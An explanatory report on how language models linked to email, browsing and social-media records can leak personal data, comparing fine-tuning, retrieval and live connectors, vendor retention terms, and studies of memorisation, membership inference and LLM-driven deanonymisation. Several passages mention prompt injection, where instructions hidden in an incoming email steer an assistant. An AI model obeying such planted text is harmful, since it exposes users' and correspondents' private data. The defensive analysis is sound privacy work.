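# Language models connected to personal data: privacy leaks, and the theft of models and data

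## How a language model is connected to private records

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its makers train it mostly on public text, so it lacks information about a particular firm's contracts or a particular person's correspondence. People who want answers about their own records, or drafts in their own style, can connect a model to those records in three ways. They can train the model further on the records, search the records each time someone asks a question and put the results in the model's input, or give an assistant live access to the account that holds them.

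With any of these connections, private text can reach someone with no right to it, or a thief can take the model or the stored data outright. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in assistants that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that when a chatbot only answered questions, a filter on its final answer could enforce privacy in one place. An assistant that searches files, calls other software and keeps notes between sessions has no single place to enforce it, because sensitive text passes through all of those steps before any answer appears.

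### Weights, tokens, adapters and indexes

Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, each with its own number. The model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next in a passage, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The model can retain particular training passages and reproduce them, even though the file contains no readable sentences.

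*Fine-tuning* continues training a working model on a smaller, chosen set of records. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and produces a full-sized file for each version, so trainers usually use a *LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter* instead. They freeze the original weights and train two thin tables of numbers beside them. For example, a weight table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A 4,096-by-8 table A and an 8-by-4,096 table B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The model then runs with W + AB in place of W. The adapter is a separate file that contains everything the training took from the private records, and it is small enough to attach to a message or forget in a shared folder. It needs the original model to run, but this gives little protection if that model is free to download.

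An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that represents the meaning of a passage. A separate model computes embeddings so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "he is having surgery" and "the operation is in March" have similar embeddings even though they share almost no words. An *index* is the searchable store of passages and their embeddings.

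### Two invented cases, and what their records contain

Two invented cases serve as examples below. The first is a firm of 40 people with 400,000 emails on its server. It wants an assistant that any employee can ask about past projects and clients. The second is a woman named Ines, who has a mailbox, several years of browser history and an archive downloaded from a social network. She wants an assistant that can help her find things in these records and write drafts that sound like her.

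In one of the firm's emails, the office manager tells the director that Daniel, a site supervisor, has a back operation on 14 March and has asked that nobody else know. Daniel neither wrote nor received this email.

Mailboxes contain information about many people in Daniel's position. Besides messages, a mailbox holds attachments (payslips, passport scans, contracts), unsent drafts, calendar invitations, and deleted items that have not yet expired. Headers record who wrote to whom and when. Other services send password-reset links and sign-in codes there. Most mail programs quote the earlier thread under each reply, so the same sentence can appear many times in a mailbox. This repetition makes a model trained on the mailbox more likely to memorise the sentence.

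A browser history lists the address, title and time of visit for each page. It contains little of the pages' content, but many search engines put the search words in the address, so the history reveals Ines's questions about symptoms, debts and other people. If her partner borrows the laptop, it includes his searches too. A social-media archive typically contains posts, photos, contact lists, login records and private messages, both sent and received.

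Consumer assistants can already draw on much of this at once. Google says its Personal Intelligence feature, which tailors the Gemini assistant to a user, can draw on sources including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the feature was available at launch to personal accounts but not business ones, so Ines could have used it and the firm could not.

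Ines can consent to the use of her own words, but not on behalf of the friend who wrote to her about a divorce. Within organisations, even the people who write a document often don't know what will happen to it. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, describes people putting names, addresses or details of legal cases into documents without realising that a search system will later ingest them.

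### The email in training

Suppose the firm fine-tunes a model. Someone exports the mailboxes, and a script turns the messages into training examples, perhaps with an incoming email as the input and the reply as the desired output. The email about Daniel is now in both the export and the training file, and neither copy keeps the mailbox's permissions. Lahjouji and Colaco note that files usually have no access rules of their own, so an assistant can read the full contents of any file it can open.

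The training run then adjusts the weights, or an adapter, in response to each example. Training programs commonly save snapshots called checkpoints so that the run can resume after a crash, and each checkpoint saved after the model has trained on the email may carry some trace of it. None of these files has a row for Daniel that an administrator could look up and delete, because whatever the model learned from the email is spread across many numbers that the model also uses for other things.

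If the firm trains through an outside provider, it sends the file to that provider. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and the records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. By default, it also keeps separate abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of those logs but does not cover files or fine-tuning jobs.

OpenAI is phasing out this way of training. It stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining active customers will not be able to start new jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The firm could instead tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines. It would then hold all the copies itself and be responsible for protecting them.

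### The email in retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects a model to records without changing the model's weights. Bodea and colleagues divide it into indexing, retrieval and generation. In indexing, software cleans the documents, cuts them into passages, computes an embedding for each passage, and stores the passages with their embeddings. In retrieval, the system computes an embedding for an employee's question and finds the few passages whose embeddings are nearest to it. In generation, the system adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

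The index stores the email about Daniel both as an embedding and as text, because the model needs the words. The text is easy to overlook. Bodea and colleagues found that people tend to assume embeddings obscure the data, and they found no work, among the papers they reviewed, on protecting the original passages. At 300 tokens an email, the firm's 400,000 messages come to roughly half a gigabyte of text, and embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers would add about 1.6 gigabytes, so all the firm's email, excluding attachments, would fit on a memory stick.

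Using the system creates more copies. Suppose an employee planning a rota asks who will be away in March. The email that mentions Daniel's operation closely matches the question, so unless the system checks permissions before it searches, the operation will end up in the model's input and probably in its answer. It can then be copied into conversation histories, system logs and caches. Bodea and colleagues warn that the contents of any of these may surface in a later query or be exposed to an unauthorised reader.

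A firm can have such an index without having decided to build one, because Microsoft automatically generates one for customers of Copilot, the assistant in its office software. The index covers each licensed user's mailbox, and the personal part of it is stored in the same place as the mailbox. Administrators can exclude shared document sites but cannot switch the indexing off. Microsoft restricts results to what the person asking already has permission to open, which would stop the employee with the rota from seeing the email, provided the firm has set its permissions correctly.

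When a model provider hosts the index, the customer decides how long it is kept. OpenAI, which calls hosted indexes vector stores, keeps them until the customer deletes them and removes them from its servers 30 days later.

### The email through a connector

A connector retrieves data when it is needed instead of copying it in advance. The user signs in to the mail account and approves a set of permissions, and the mail service issues an *access token*, a stored credential that lets the assistant's software into the account without the password. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens that make up text.) After that, a question can trigger a search of the mailbox. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks its Claude assistant, "What did Sarah say about the project deadline?", and Claude searches Gmail, answers, and cites the emails it used.

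Some connectors can also send, change or delete things. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can enable read and write actions separately. Until recently, customers could also have OpenAI index an account ahead of time, but the company has withdrawn that option, leaving only live access for sources such as Google Drive. The connected service may also receive relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, of what the assistant remembers about the user, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

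Text retrieved live becomes part of the conversation, so a copy can remain afterwards. OpenAI retrieves only the passages it needs, rather than the whole file, and retains them under the same rules as the rest of the chat. Anthropic stores retrieved data on its servers with the chat, and deleting the chat deletes that data. It also logs the parameters and responses of the calls that its assistant makes to connected services. Microsoft keeps the text of Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder of a mailbox. If the director asks Copilot to summarise the week, a second account of Daniel's operation may end up in that folder, in the same mailbox as the first.

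Information from a connected account can also persist in an assistant's saved memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memory, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access but does not delete what is already stored. Copilot's memories also outlast the conversations that produced them. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that they are stored as contact entries in a hidden subfolder and are not covered by the retention policies that a firm can apply to its other records.

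*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case close to Daniel's, in which a scheduling assistant has stored a medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The company hosting the assistant can see that the software consulted the memory, and the booking service sees the chosen time. A later session can recover the restriction from a summary that the assistant wrote for itself. Deleting the original record leaves all these traces in place, and each must be removed separately.

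Suppose, then, that the firm deletes the office manager's email from the mail server. These are the things that could still expose it:

| What remains | Route | Who usually holds it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox export and training file | Training | The firm, and the provider if the firm uploaded it | Deleting every copy of the file |
| Weights, adapter, checkpoints | Training | Whoever ran the training | Discarding them, or retraining without the email |
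| Passage and embedding | Retrieval | The firm or the host of the index | An index update that follows deletions, or removal by hand |
| Prompts, answers and logs | Retrieval, live access | The assistant's provider, sometimes the firm too | Deleting the chat, or the end of the retention period |
| Saved memory | Live access, ordinary chats | The provider, or a hidden mailbox folder | Deleting the memory itself |
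| Access token | Live access | The operator of the assistant | Revoking it |

The access token contains no text, but it belongs in the table because it gives access to the rest of the mailbox, including any reply that quotes the deleted email.

### Five parties who could expose the data

Lahjouji and Colaco classify adversaries by intent, by position, and by whether they see only the final answer or also the steps before it. Five adversary positions cover most of the possible cases for the firm and Ines.

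An ordinary user is allowed to ask the system questions and sees the answers. The employee with the rota is one such user, and can learn about Daniel without any bad intent. A determined user can learn more by asking many questions designed to draw out stored text.

An outsider who can only send content, such as an email to the firm or a comment under one of Ines's posts, can still get text in front of the assistant. The model may treat that text as an instruction to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. The outsider doesn't need access to the mailbox, because the assistant accesses it with the user's permissions.

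Insiders are administrators, engineers and contractors whose work gives them access to training files, indexes or logs. They can read passages that a filter on the final answer would block.

The provider runs the model or hosts the data, and often holds copies that the customer cannot inspect. Its promises not to train on customer data cover only some of the data it can access. OpenAI, for example, does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, but makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, text they paste in and anything ChatGPT includes in its response. Google (2026) also has human reviewers, some of them employed by outside service providers, look at part of the data it collects through its Gemini apps, and asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

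A thief who copies the index gets the emails themselves. Stealing the adapter and its base model gives the thief a private copy of the system, which they can question for as long as they like with no permission checks, no rate limits and nobody reading the logs. A stolen access token also gives access to new mail, but only until someone revokes it.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. An employee who copies the index before resigning is first an insider and then a thief. Ines is the only user and administrator of her assistant, so she has little to fear from ordinary users or insiders on her own side as long as she doesn't share it. She is still at risk from the outsider, the provider and the thief, and her settings expose her correspondents' messages to all three.

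## Choosing between training, retrieval and live access

Retrieval and live access suit questions of fact, and only live access lets an assistant act in an account. In the main experiment on imitating how someone writes, showing the model a few of the person's earlier documents worked much better than training, the more obvious method. The comparison below starts with usefulness, because neither the firm nor Ines should accept a privacy risk for a method that works badly.

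### Finding facts and taking actions

Suppose an employee asks which supplier replaced the faulty pumps at a client's site. A retrieval system can find the email, answer from it and link to it, so the employee can check. A model fine-tuned on the same email may not have retained the supplier's name, and may produce a plausible wrong one instead. The model also contains nothing from emails sent after training, so the firm would have to keep retraining it. Live access always uses the current mailbox, but it depends on the mail service's own search, and each employee's connection reaches only the mail that employee can open.

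Training and retrieval change only the text a model produces. To file a message or book a meeting, an assistant needs a connector with permission to make changes, and the company that runs the mailbox decides what connectors can do. From 1 February 2027, Google will require tools driven by AI agents to reach Gmail, Drive and Calendar through its own servers (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to other software. In late November the Gmail server let an assistant search, read, label and draft messages, but Google offered the tools for sending and replying only to partners. Business customers and developers complained that the new controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. A connector that can draft but not send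 is better for privacy, because a person has to send each message and can read it first.

### Writing in someone's style

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested two ways of tailoring a model to one person. They used the seven tasks of LaMP, a public benchmark that pairs each test question with one user's past documents. In three tasks, the model predicts which paper an author would cite, how a user would tag a film, or how many stars a reviewer would give a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a scholarly paper's title, an email subject line, or a tweet reworded in the user's style. The base model was FlanT5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion weights.

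Salemi and Zamani tested retrieval by searching each user's documents and placing four of them in the model's input. To test training, they turned each user's documents into exercises, such as an email as the input and its subject line as the desired output, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Averaged over the seven tasks, retrieval improved on the untailored model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%.

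Two of the tasks are close to what Ines wants. Their scores use ROUGE-1, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. On email subject lines, the untailored model scored 0.335, the best adapter 0.343, retrieval 0.433, and the best combination of adapter and retrieval 0.437. On tweets, adapters made no difference and retrieval raised the score from 0.449 to 0.461.

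These results are less decisive for Ines because she has years of sent mail, whereas users in the email task had 56 past emails on average and those in the tweet task had 16 past tweets. Across all the tasks, users with more documents were more likely to benefit from an adapter and less likely to benefit from retrieval. Salemi and Zamani attribute the retrieval result to the difficulty of finding the right documents in a larger pile. They counted only whether each user's score rose or fell, so these trends don't show how much an adapter would gain from a large mailbox.

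Other features of the test probably make retrieval look weaker than it is today. The model accepted only 512 tokens of input, and the average email nearly filled that space before the system added any examples. Current models accept far longer inputs, so Ines's assistant could use dozens of her messages at once. Subject lines average about seven words, so they are a poor test of whether a model can write a whole letter that sounds like her.

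In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues argue for giving each user an adapter. They say that retrieval often misses complex and changing patterns in a person's behaviour, and that personal adapters let users own their part of the model.

Ines may not need to build anything. In September 2026 OpenAI was testing Writing Style, a ChatGPT feature that imitates a user's tone by drawing on connected apps such as Gmail and Slack. *ChatGPT quiere leer tu Gmail para copiar cómo escribes* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed the test but had not clearly explained how long it keeps the messages it analyses or whether it trains future models on them.

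Salemi and Zamani call both of their methods privacy-preserving because each user's adapter or prompt contains only that user's data. This protects customers from one another, but it doesn't protect the friend whose divorce is discussed in Ines's mailbox, or guard against someone who steals the adapter. Salemi and Zamani did not test whether anyone could recover private text from an adapter.

### Permissions, deletion, tracing and theft

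A retrieval system can check who is asking before it searches, and live access is limited by the permissions of the account it uses. A fine-tuned model can't apply such limits, because every employee queries the same weights. The firm could avoid this by training one adapter per employee, using only the mail that the employee may open. The adapters would need little storage, since a small one for FlanT5-XXL takes 55 megabytes and 40 would take 2.2 gigabytes. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters in experiments that used just over 10,000 hours of GPU time, or about a quarter of an hour per adapter. But their users had at most a couple of hundred documents on average, while the firm's mailboxes average 10,000 emails. The firm would also have to retrain an adapter whenever someone changed role.

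Small adapters make deletion more practical. If Daniel asks the firm to remove the email about his operation, it can discard each adapter that was trained on it and train replacements without it. Retraining a full-sized model would be far more expensive. Deleting a passage from an index is quicker still. With live access, deleting the email from the mailbox keeps it out of later searches but doesn't remove copies already made.

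If colleagues start discussing the operation, the firm will want to know how they found out. A system that uses retrieval or live access can record which passages it gave to whom. With a fine-tuned model, the firm can log questions and answers, but the log won't connect an answer to a particular training email. The subscription also affects what an administrator can see. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI gives authorised administrators records that can include the request ChatGPT sent to a connected app and the related response. Administrators on its Business plan do not automatically get access to members' private conversations.

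Retrieval is the most vulnerable to theft, because anyone who copies an unencrypted index can read about Daniel the same day. Someone who steals an adapter has to query the model to extract whatever the adapter retained from training, and this may not work. Adapters may also retain less than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a workshop paper that ran an extraction attack on three language models, reports lower privacy risks for models tuned through a small set of weights. Live access creates no second store to copy, so a thief would target the access token instead. The combination of adapter and retrieval that scored best in Salemi and Zamani's tests exposes both the adapter and the index to theft.

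### Is retrieval simply safer?

Vendors often present retrieval as the safer choice because private records stay out of the weights. In *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, Fu, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven membership inference attacks against models trained on the data and systems that retrieve it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data or the index. Someone who suspects that an email about Daniel's back exists might confirm it this way without getting the system to reproduce the email.

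The researchers started from Llama-2-7B, an open model. They fine-tuned one copy with a LoRA adapter. They left the other unchanged and gave it the five passages most similar to each question. The data came from TriviaQA and SQuAD, two public sets of questions with supporting text from Wikipedia. Most of the attacks depend on the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

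Fu and colleagues report each attack's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.62 for the fine-tuned model and 0.53 for retrieval across both datasets and all seven attacks, so the vendors' claim has some support.

Despite the average, two of the seven attacks did slightly better against retrieval than against fine-tuning. A third, called Recall, averaged 0.40 against retrieval, but that figure overstates the protection. An attacker who noticed the pattern could reverse the scores and get 0.60, close to the 0.62 Recall achieved against the fine-tuned model. Fu and colleagues also cite attacks designed for retrieval systems, but did not run them. And the base model had probably seen much of Wikipedia in its original training, so the results are a weak guide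 to private email.

Membership inference also doesn't measure the most direct way that retrieval leaks data. A system could do well on these tests and still show the whole email about Daniel to the employee with the rota.

The same paper proposes a defence for both kinds of system. The connected model and an unmodified one each answer the question, and a third model writes the final answer from their two responses. On TriviaQA, this cut the average attack AUC against the fine-tuned model from 0.673 to 0.525, while exactly correct answers fell from 35.6% to 33.2%. Some of the improvement is illusory, because one attack's AUC fell from 0.45 to 0.23, and reversing its predictions would give 0.77. The defence also requires running three models for every answer.

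On this evidence, retrieval is somewhat safer than fine-tuning when the attacker is an outsider who can only ask questions, provided the permission checks work. Retrieval is more dangerous if those checks fail or if someone steals the index.

### Running the model locally or using a hosted one

If a model runs on the user's own machine, the provider can't expose the data, because no outside company keeps logs or has staff who might review them. The main constraint is memory. FlanT5-XXL takes 45 gigabytes with each weight stored in four bytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte would bring it down to about 5.5 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. This technique is common but reduces quality somewhat. Models of that size are also weaker than the best hosted ones, especially on tasks with many steps.

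Running a model locally also makes the owner responsible for security. If Ines loses an unencrypted laptop, she exposes the index on it. A local model can still follow instructions hidden in an email, and it may send data out if it has internet access. The Google rule that Smith quotes covers tools driven by any AI model, so it still applies if a local model reads Gmail live. Searching a downloaded archive would avoid that restriction.

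Anthropic, like OpenAI, offers some businesses zero data retention, but they must turn retention on to use certain designated models. A beta launched in November 2026 is meant to remove that conflict. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) includes accounts from customers who keep the conversation logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the misuse detection. The early testers were large companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Customers' text still passes through Anthropic's system while the model answers, so the arrangement protects more against a later leak of stored logs than against a compromise of the live service.

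### What the main assistants read, keep and train on

The terms below are those in force in late 2026. The biggest difference between consumer and business accounts is in training.

| Assistant and account | What it may read | How long data stays | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Connected apps, within the account's permissions | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Not directly on Google app data; answers and pasted text can be used unless the user opts out |
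| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | The same, within limits set by administrators | Depends on workspace settings | Off by default |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Connected accounts; web pages through Claude for Chrome | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | On chats if the user allows it; raw connector content excluded |
| Claude for business, API | Connected accounts; whatever the customer's software sends | Saved chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; API data normally up to 30 days | Outside the consumer training setting |
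| Gemini, personal | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Chat, Search, Maps, Contacts, Wallet, Photos, YouTube | Activity remains after an app is disconnected, until deleted | On prompts, answers and excerpts if Keep Activity is on |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail and files the user can already open | Prompts and answers stay in a hidden mailbox folder | Check the firm's Microsoft contract |

Gemini's terms allow more training on private email than the others do. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* rules out training directly on a user's Gmail inbox. But if the Keep Activity setting is on, Google trains models on the summaries and excerpts that Gemini uses to answer prompts. When an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. The message about Daniel is short, so if the office manager had sent it to the director's personal Gmail account and he had then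 asked Gemini about staffing in March, all of it could have become training data.

Whether Anthropic may train on an email can depend on how Claude accessed it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) excludes raw connector content from training but includes data collected through Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, if the user allows training. On that wording, Anthropic could not train on an email that Claude fetched through the Gmail connector, but might be able to if Claude read the same email on the Gmail website. The exclusion also doesn't cover text that someone copies into the chat. Anthropic published these terms in March. A revised privacy policy took effect on 8 July and, according to Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026), adds detail on how personal data is used when Claude acts as an agent.

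According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who withdraws permission to train on their chats stops future training on them, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. Anthropic also keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same period for businesses, although the consumer training choice does not apply to Anthropic's commercial services.

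According to OpenAI, turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT also keeps connected data that appears in a user's conversations out of training. OpenAI no longer offers advance indexing to individuals, but administrators of eligible workspaces can still set it up for Google Drive. That index remains when an employee disconnects a personal link to Drive.

### What the firm and Ines should choose

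The firm wants factual answers for 40 people with different permissions, which favors retrieval. The index should contain shared project and client mail but no personnel correspondence, so that a permissions mistake cannot expose it. Employees can use live access for their own mailboxes. Fine-tuning would produce less reliable answers and give all 40 employees access to whatever the model retained about Daniel.

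The firm should pay for business accounts and keep work mail out of personal ones. This takes some enforcement, because the two are now easy to mix. In *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT*, Singh (2026) describes managing four accounts, for work and personal mail, from one ChatGPT account. If that account were on a personal plan, the consumer terms would apply to the firm's email. If the firm uses Google Workspace, its administrator can refuse the ChatGPT app access to work accounts. If it uses Microsoft 365 with Claude, it can label personnel emails as sensitive and block Claude from reading them. Anthropic offers this blocking only on a "best-effort basis" (*Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*), so the firm should still keep those emails out of the index.

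Ines doesn't have to manage permissions between colleagues. She should keep her browser history and social-media archive on her laptop, in an encrypted index searched by a local model, because they contain her most private questions and her friends' messages. At the rate estimated for the firm, an index of even 40,000 messages would take up only about 0.2 gigabytes. The choice is less clear for her email. If she uses Gmail, Google already holds her mail, so connecting Gemini would put it to new uses but wouldn't share it with another company. A hosted assistant with training turned off is a reasonable choice if the local model's answers aren't good enough.

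For drafts, she should start with retrieval and have the assistant look up several messages she has sent to the same person. If the drafts don't sound like her, she probably has enough sent mail to make an adapter worth trying. She should train it only on her own words and keep the adapter file on her laptop. Whichever she uses, she should let the assistant read and draft but not send, since a stranger's email could contain instructions that it follows.

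## Selecting, cleaning and deleting people's records

The firm now has to turn its emails into an index, and Ines has to prepare her sent mail in case she trains an adapter. Both should first leave out whatever the assistant doesn't need, then remove passwords and codes, then remove duplicates, and finally mask names and other identifiers. Masking comes last because it is the least reliable step and needs the most checking by a person, which is easier when there is less text.

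The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, recommends a similar order for training data taken from the web. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), calls for precise collection criteria, an inventory of the data and filters to exclude unneeded categories. Masking the data or replacing it with synthetic text comes after collection.

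### Leaving things out

The firm will index only shared project and client mail, and it should leave out drafts and deleted items. This keeps out the office manager's email about Daniel, but not a project thread in which the director mentions that Daniel is having back surgery and someone else must run the site in March.

To catch such messages, the firm can run a model locally to flag passages about health, pay or discipline for a person to review. The model will miss some. If 2,000 emails mention someone's health and it flags 95% of them, 100 will go unreviewed.

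Ines should train an adapter only on her own words. That means leaving out incoming messages even as inputs, though the model would learn to imitate only her replies. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether names leak when they appear only in inputs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. They then gave the tuned and untuned models the 50 tokens before a name in the records, plus the name's first letter. The tuned model completed the name correctly 91 times and the untuned one 25 times, though each total covered only 15 distinct names. Without the first letter, each model succeeded once.

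The effect was small in that test, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage in larger models. But Ines can easily avoid the risk by replacing each incoming message with a short description, such as "a friend asks to move dinner to Friday".

### Passwords and codes

A leaked password can open a whole account, so the firm should delete passwords and codes outright. Sign-in codes and reset links come from predictable senders, so software can drop those messages. Software can also find access keys for online services, which often have a fixed format. Passwords typed into ordinary sentences are harder to spot, so someone should review the text around words such as "login" and "PIN". The firm should also change every working password it finds, because the original email is still in the mailbox and the filter has probably missed other copies.

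### Duplicates and reply chains

If four people exchange ten emails in one thread and each reply quotes all the earlier messages, the last email contains ten texts, the one before it nine, and so on. The thread therefore contains 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 texts, or n(n + 1)/2 for a thread of n messages. If everyone gets every email, the four mailboxes together hold 220 copies of the ten texts people wrote, including 40 copies of the opening message.

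Each email has an ID in its header, and keeping one email per ID reduces the 220 texts to 55. The remaining emails all differ, so comparing whole emails can't reduce the number further. The software also has to strip quoted text to get down to the ten original messages. It can recognise quotations from marks such as a ">" at the start of a line. Sometimes a quotation is the only surviving copy of a useful message, so the software should check that it has the original before it strips the quotation. But if the firm left the original out on purpose, the quotation has to be removed too. Otherwise the director's reply to the office manager would put information about Daniel's operation back in the index.

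Copies of forwarded messages and standard notices often differ by only a few words. To find them, a program can split each text into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. It might treat the texts as duplicates if the result is above 0.8. Comparing every pair among 400,000 emails would take about 80 billion comparisons, so programs usually compute a short fingerprint of each text first and use the fingerprints to select likely matches to compare.

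Removing duplicates reduces memorisation and leaves fewer copies to find when a record later has to be deleted, but it does not make the remaining text safe. In the hospital data, Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. But they counted a name's appearances across different documents, so the result doesn't undermine the case for removing copies of the same passage.

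### Why masking falls short

Masking replaces identifiers with placeholders, so that "Daniel" becomes "[PERSON 17]". If someone keeps a table that connects the placeholders to the names, European law calls the result *pseudonymised*. Text is *anonymous* only if nobody can reasonably work out who it is about.

Software can find phone numbers and email addresses by their format. Names have no fixed format, so Szep and colleagues had to combine pattern matching, a language model and manual checks to find them in the hospital discharge records.

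Even perfect masking leaves context that can identify someone. Anyone reading the office manager's email would still learn that a site supervisor has a back operation on 14 March. If the firm has three site supervisors and only one is away that month, colleagues can work out who it is.

Strangers can often identify people from records with the names removed too, now that language models have made the work cheap. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They turned each user's posts into a profile and removed names, handles and identifying links, but kept details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the 338 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and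 $4.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are easier to identify than most. A smaller test on redacted text is closer to the firm's situation. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed their past research. The researchers had no confirmed identities to check against, but they judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly.

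To search across many people, Lermen and colleagues had one model extract revealing details from each person's posts, used embeddings to find similar profiles, and had a stronger model compare the best candidates. At a threshold where 99% of its matches were correct, this method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older technique. At the same threshold, it matched only 2.8% of Reddit users who had posted in different film communities.

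Masking is still worthwhile for bank details, identity numbers and home addresses, which the firm's assistant never needs. Masking every name would make the index less useful, because employees will ask who dealt with a particular client. To protect the personal data it doesn't mask, the firm has to rely on leaving records out of the index and on access permissions. It should protect masked text as carefully as the original.

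### Replacing real mail with generated mail

A firm that wants to fine-tune a model without using real correspondence can have a language model write imitation emails and train on those. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Enron archive, a public collection of emails from an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data included the archive. They gave the 12-billion-weight model the openings of about 2,200 Enron emails, had it write the rest, and fine-tuned three smaller models on the results.

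They then showed each model five names with their email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and counted a leak if the model produced an address very close to the real one. Leaks rose from 36 to 52 in the smallest model, from 41 to 53 in the middle one and from 48 to 58 in the largest. Akkus and colleagues think leaks rose because the generated emails resembled the old training data closely enough to strengthen the model's recall of it. About 2,000 generated samples contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses.

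These are worst-case figures, since the researchers searched for the training settings that leaked most. The figures also compare tuned models with untuned ones, so they don't show that generated mail leaks more than real mail would. Recall may not explain the whole increase, because leaks also rose for some prompts in OPT, a model family originally trained without email. Those models may have learned how companies form addresses, for instance from an initial and a surname, or picked up names that the generator had copied from its prompts.

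Generated text can contain real details whichever explanation is right. If the firm uses generated emails, it should give the generator a description of the kind of email it wants instead of a real one, and check the output for real names and copied passages.

### How one person's data affects what leaks about others

Adding or removing one person's details can change what a model reveals about somebody else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues studied this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, using each address only once, and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2-XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion weights. The first copy was trained on 10% of the addresses, and each later copy on the previous copy's addresses plus another 10%. They gave every copy 25,000 short prompts taken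 from ordinary web pages and counted the training addresses it produced.

The model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283, about five times as many. Adding addresses also exposed people who were already in the data. For addresses that both models in a pair were trained on, the model with more data leaked more in 41 of 45 comparisons, and in the first group leakage grew more than sevenfold.

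Similar text seems to cause much of this. In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which a model did not output an address soon after training on it but did after later training on other text. When they removed later passages that contained the same names, the model stopped producing all but ten of these addresses.

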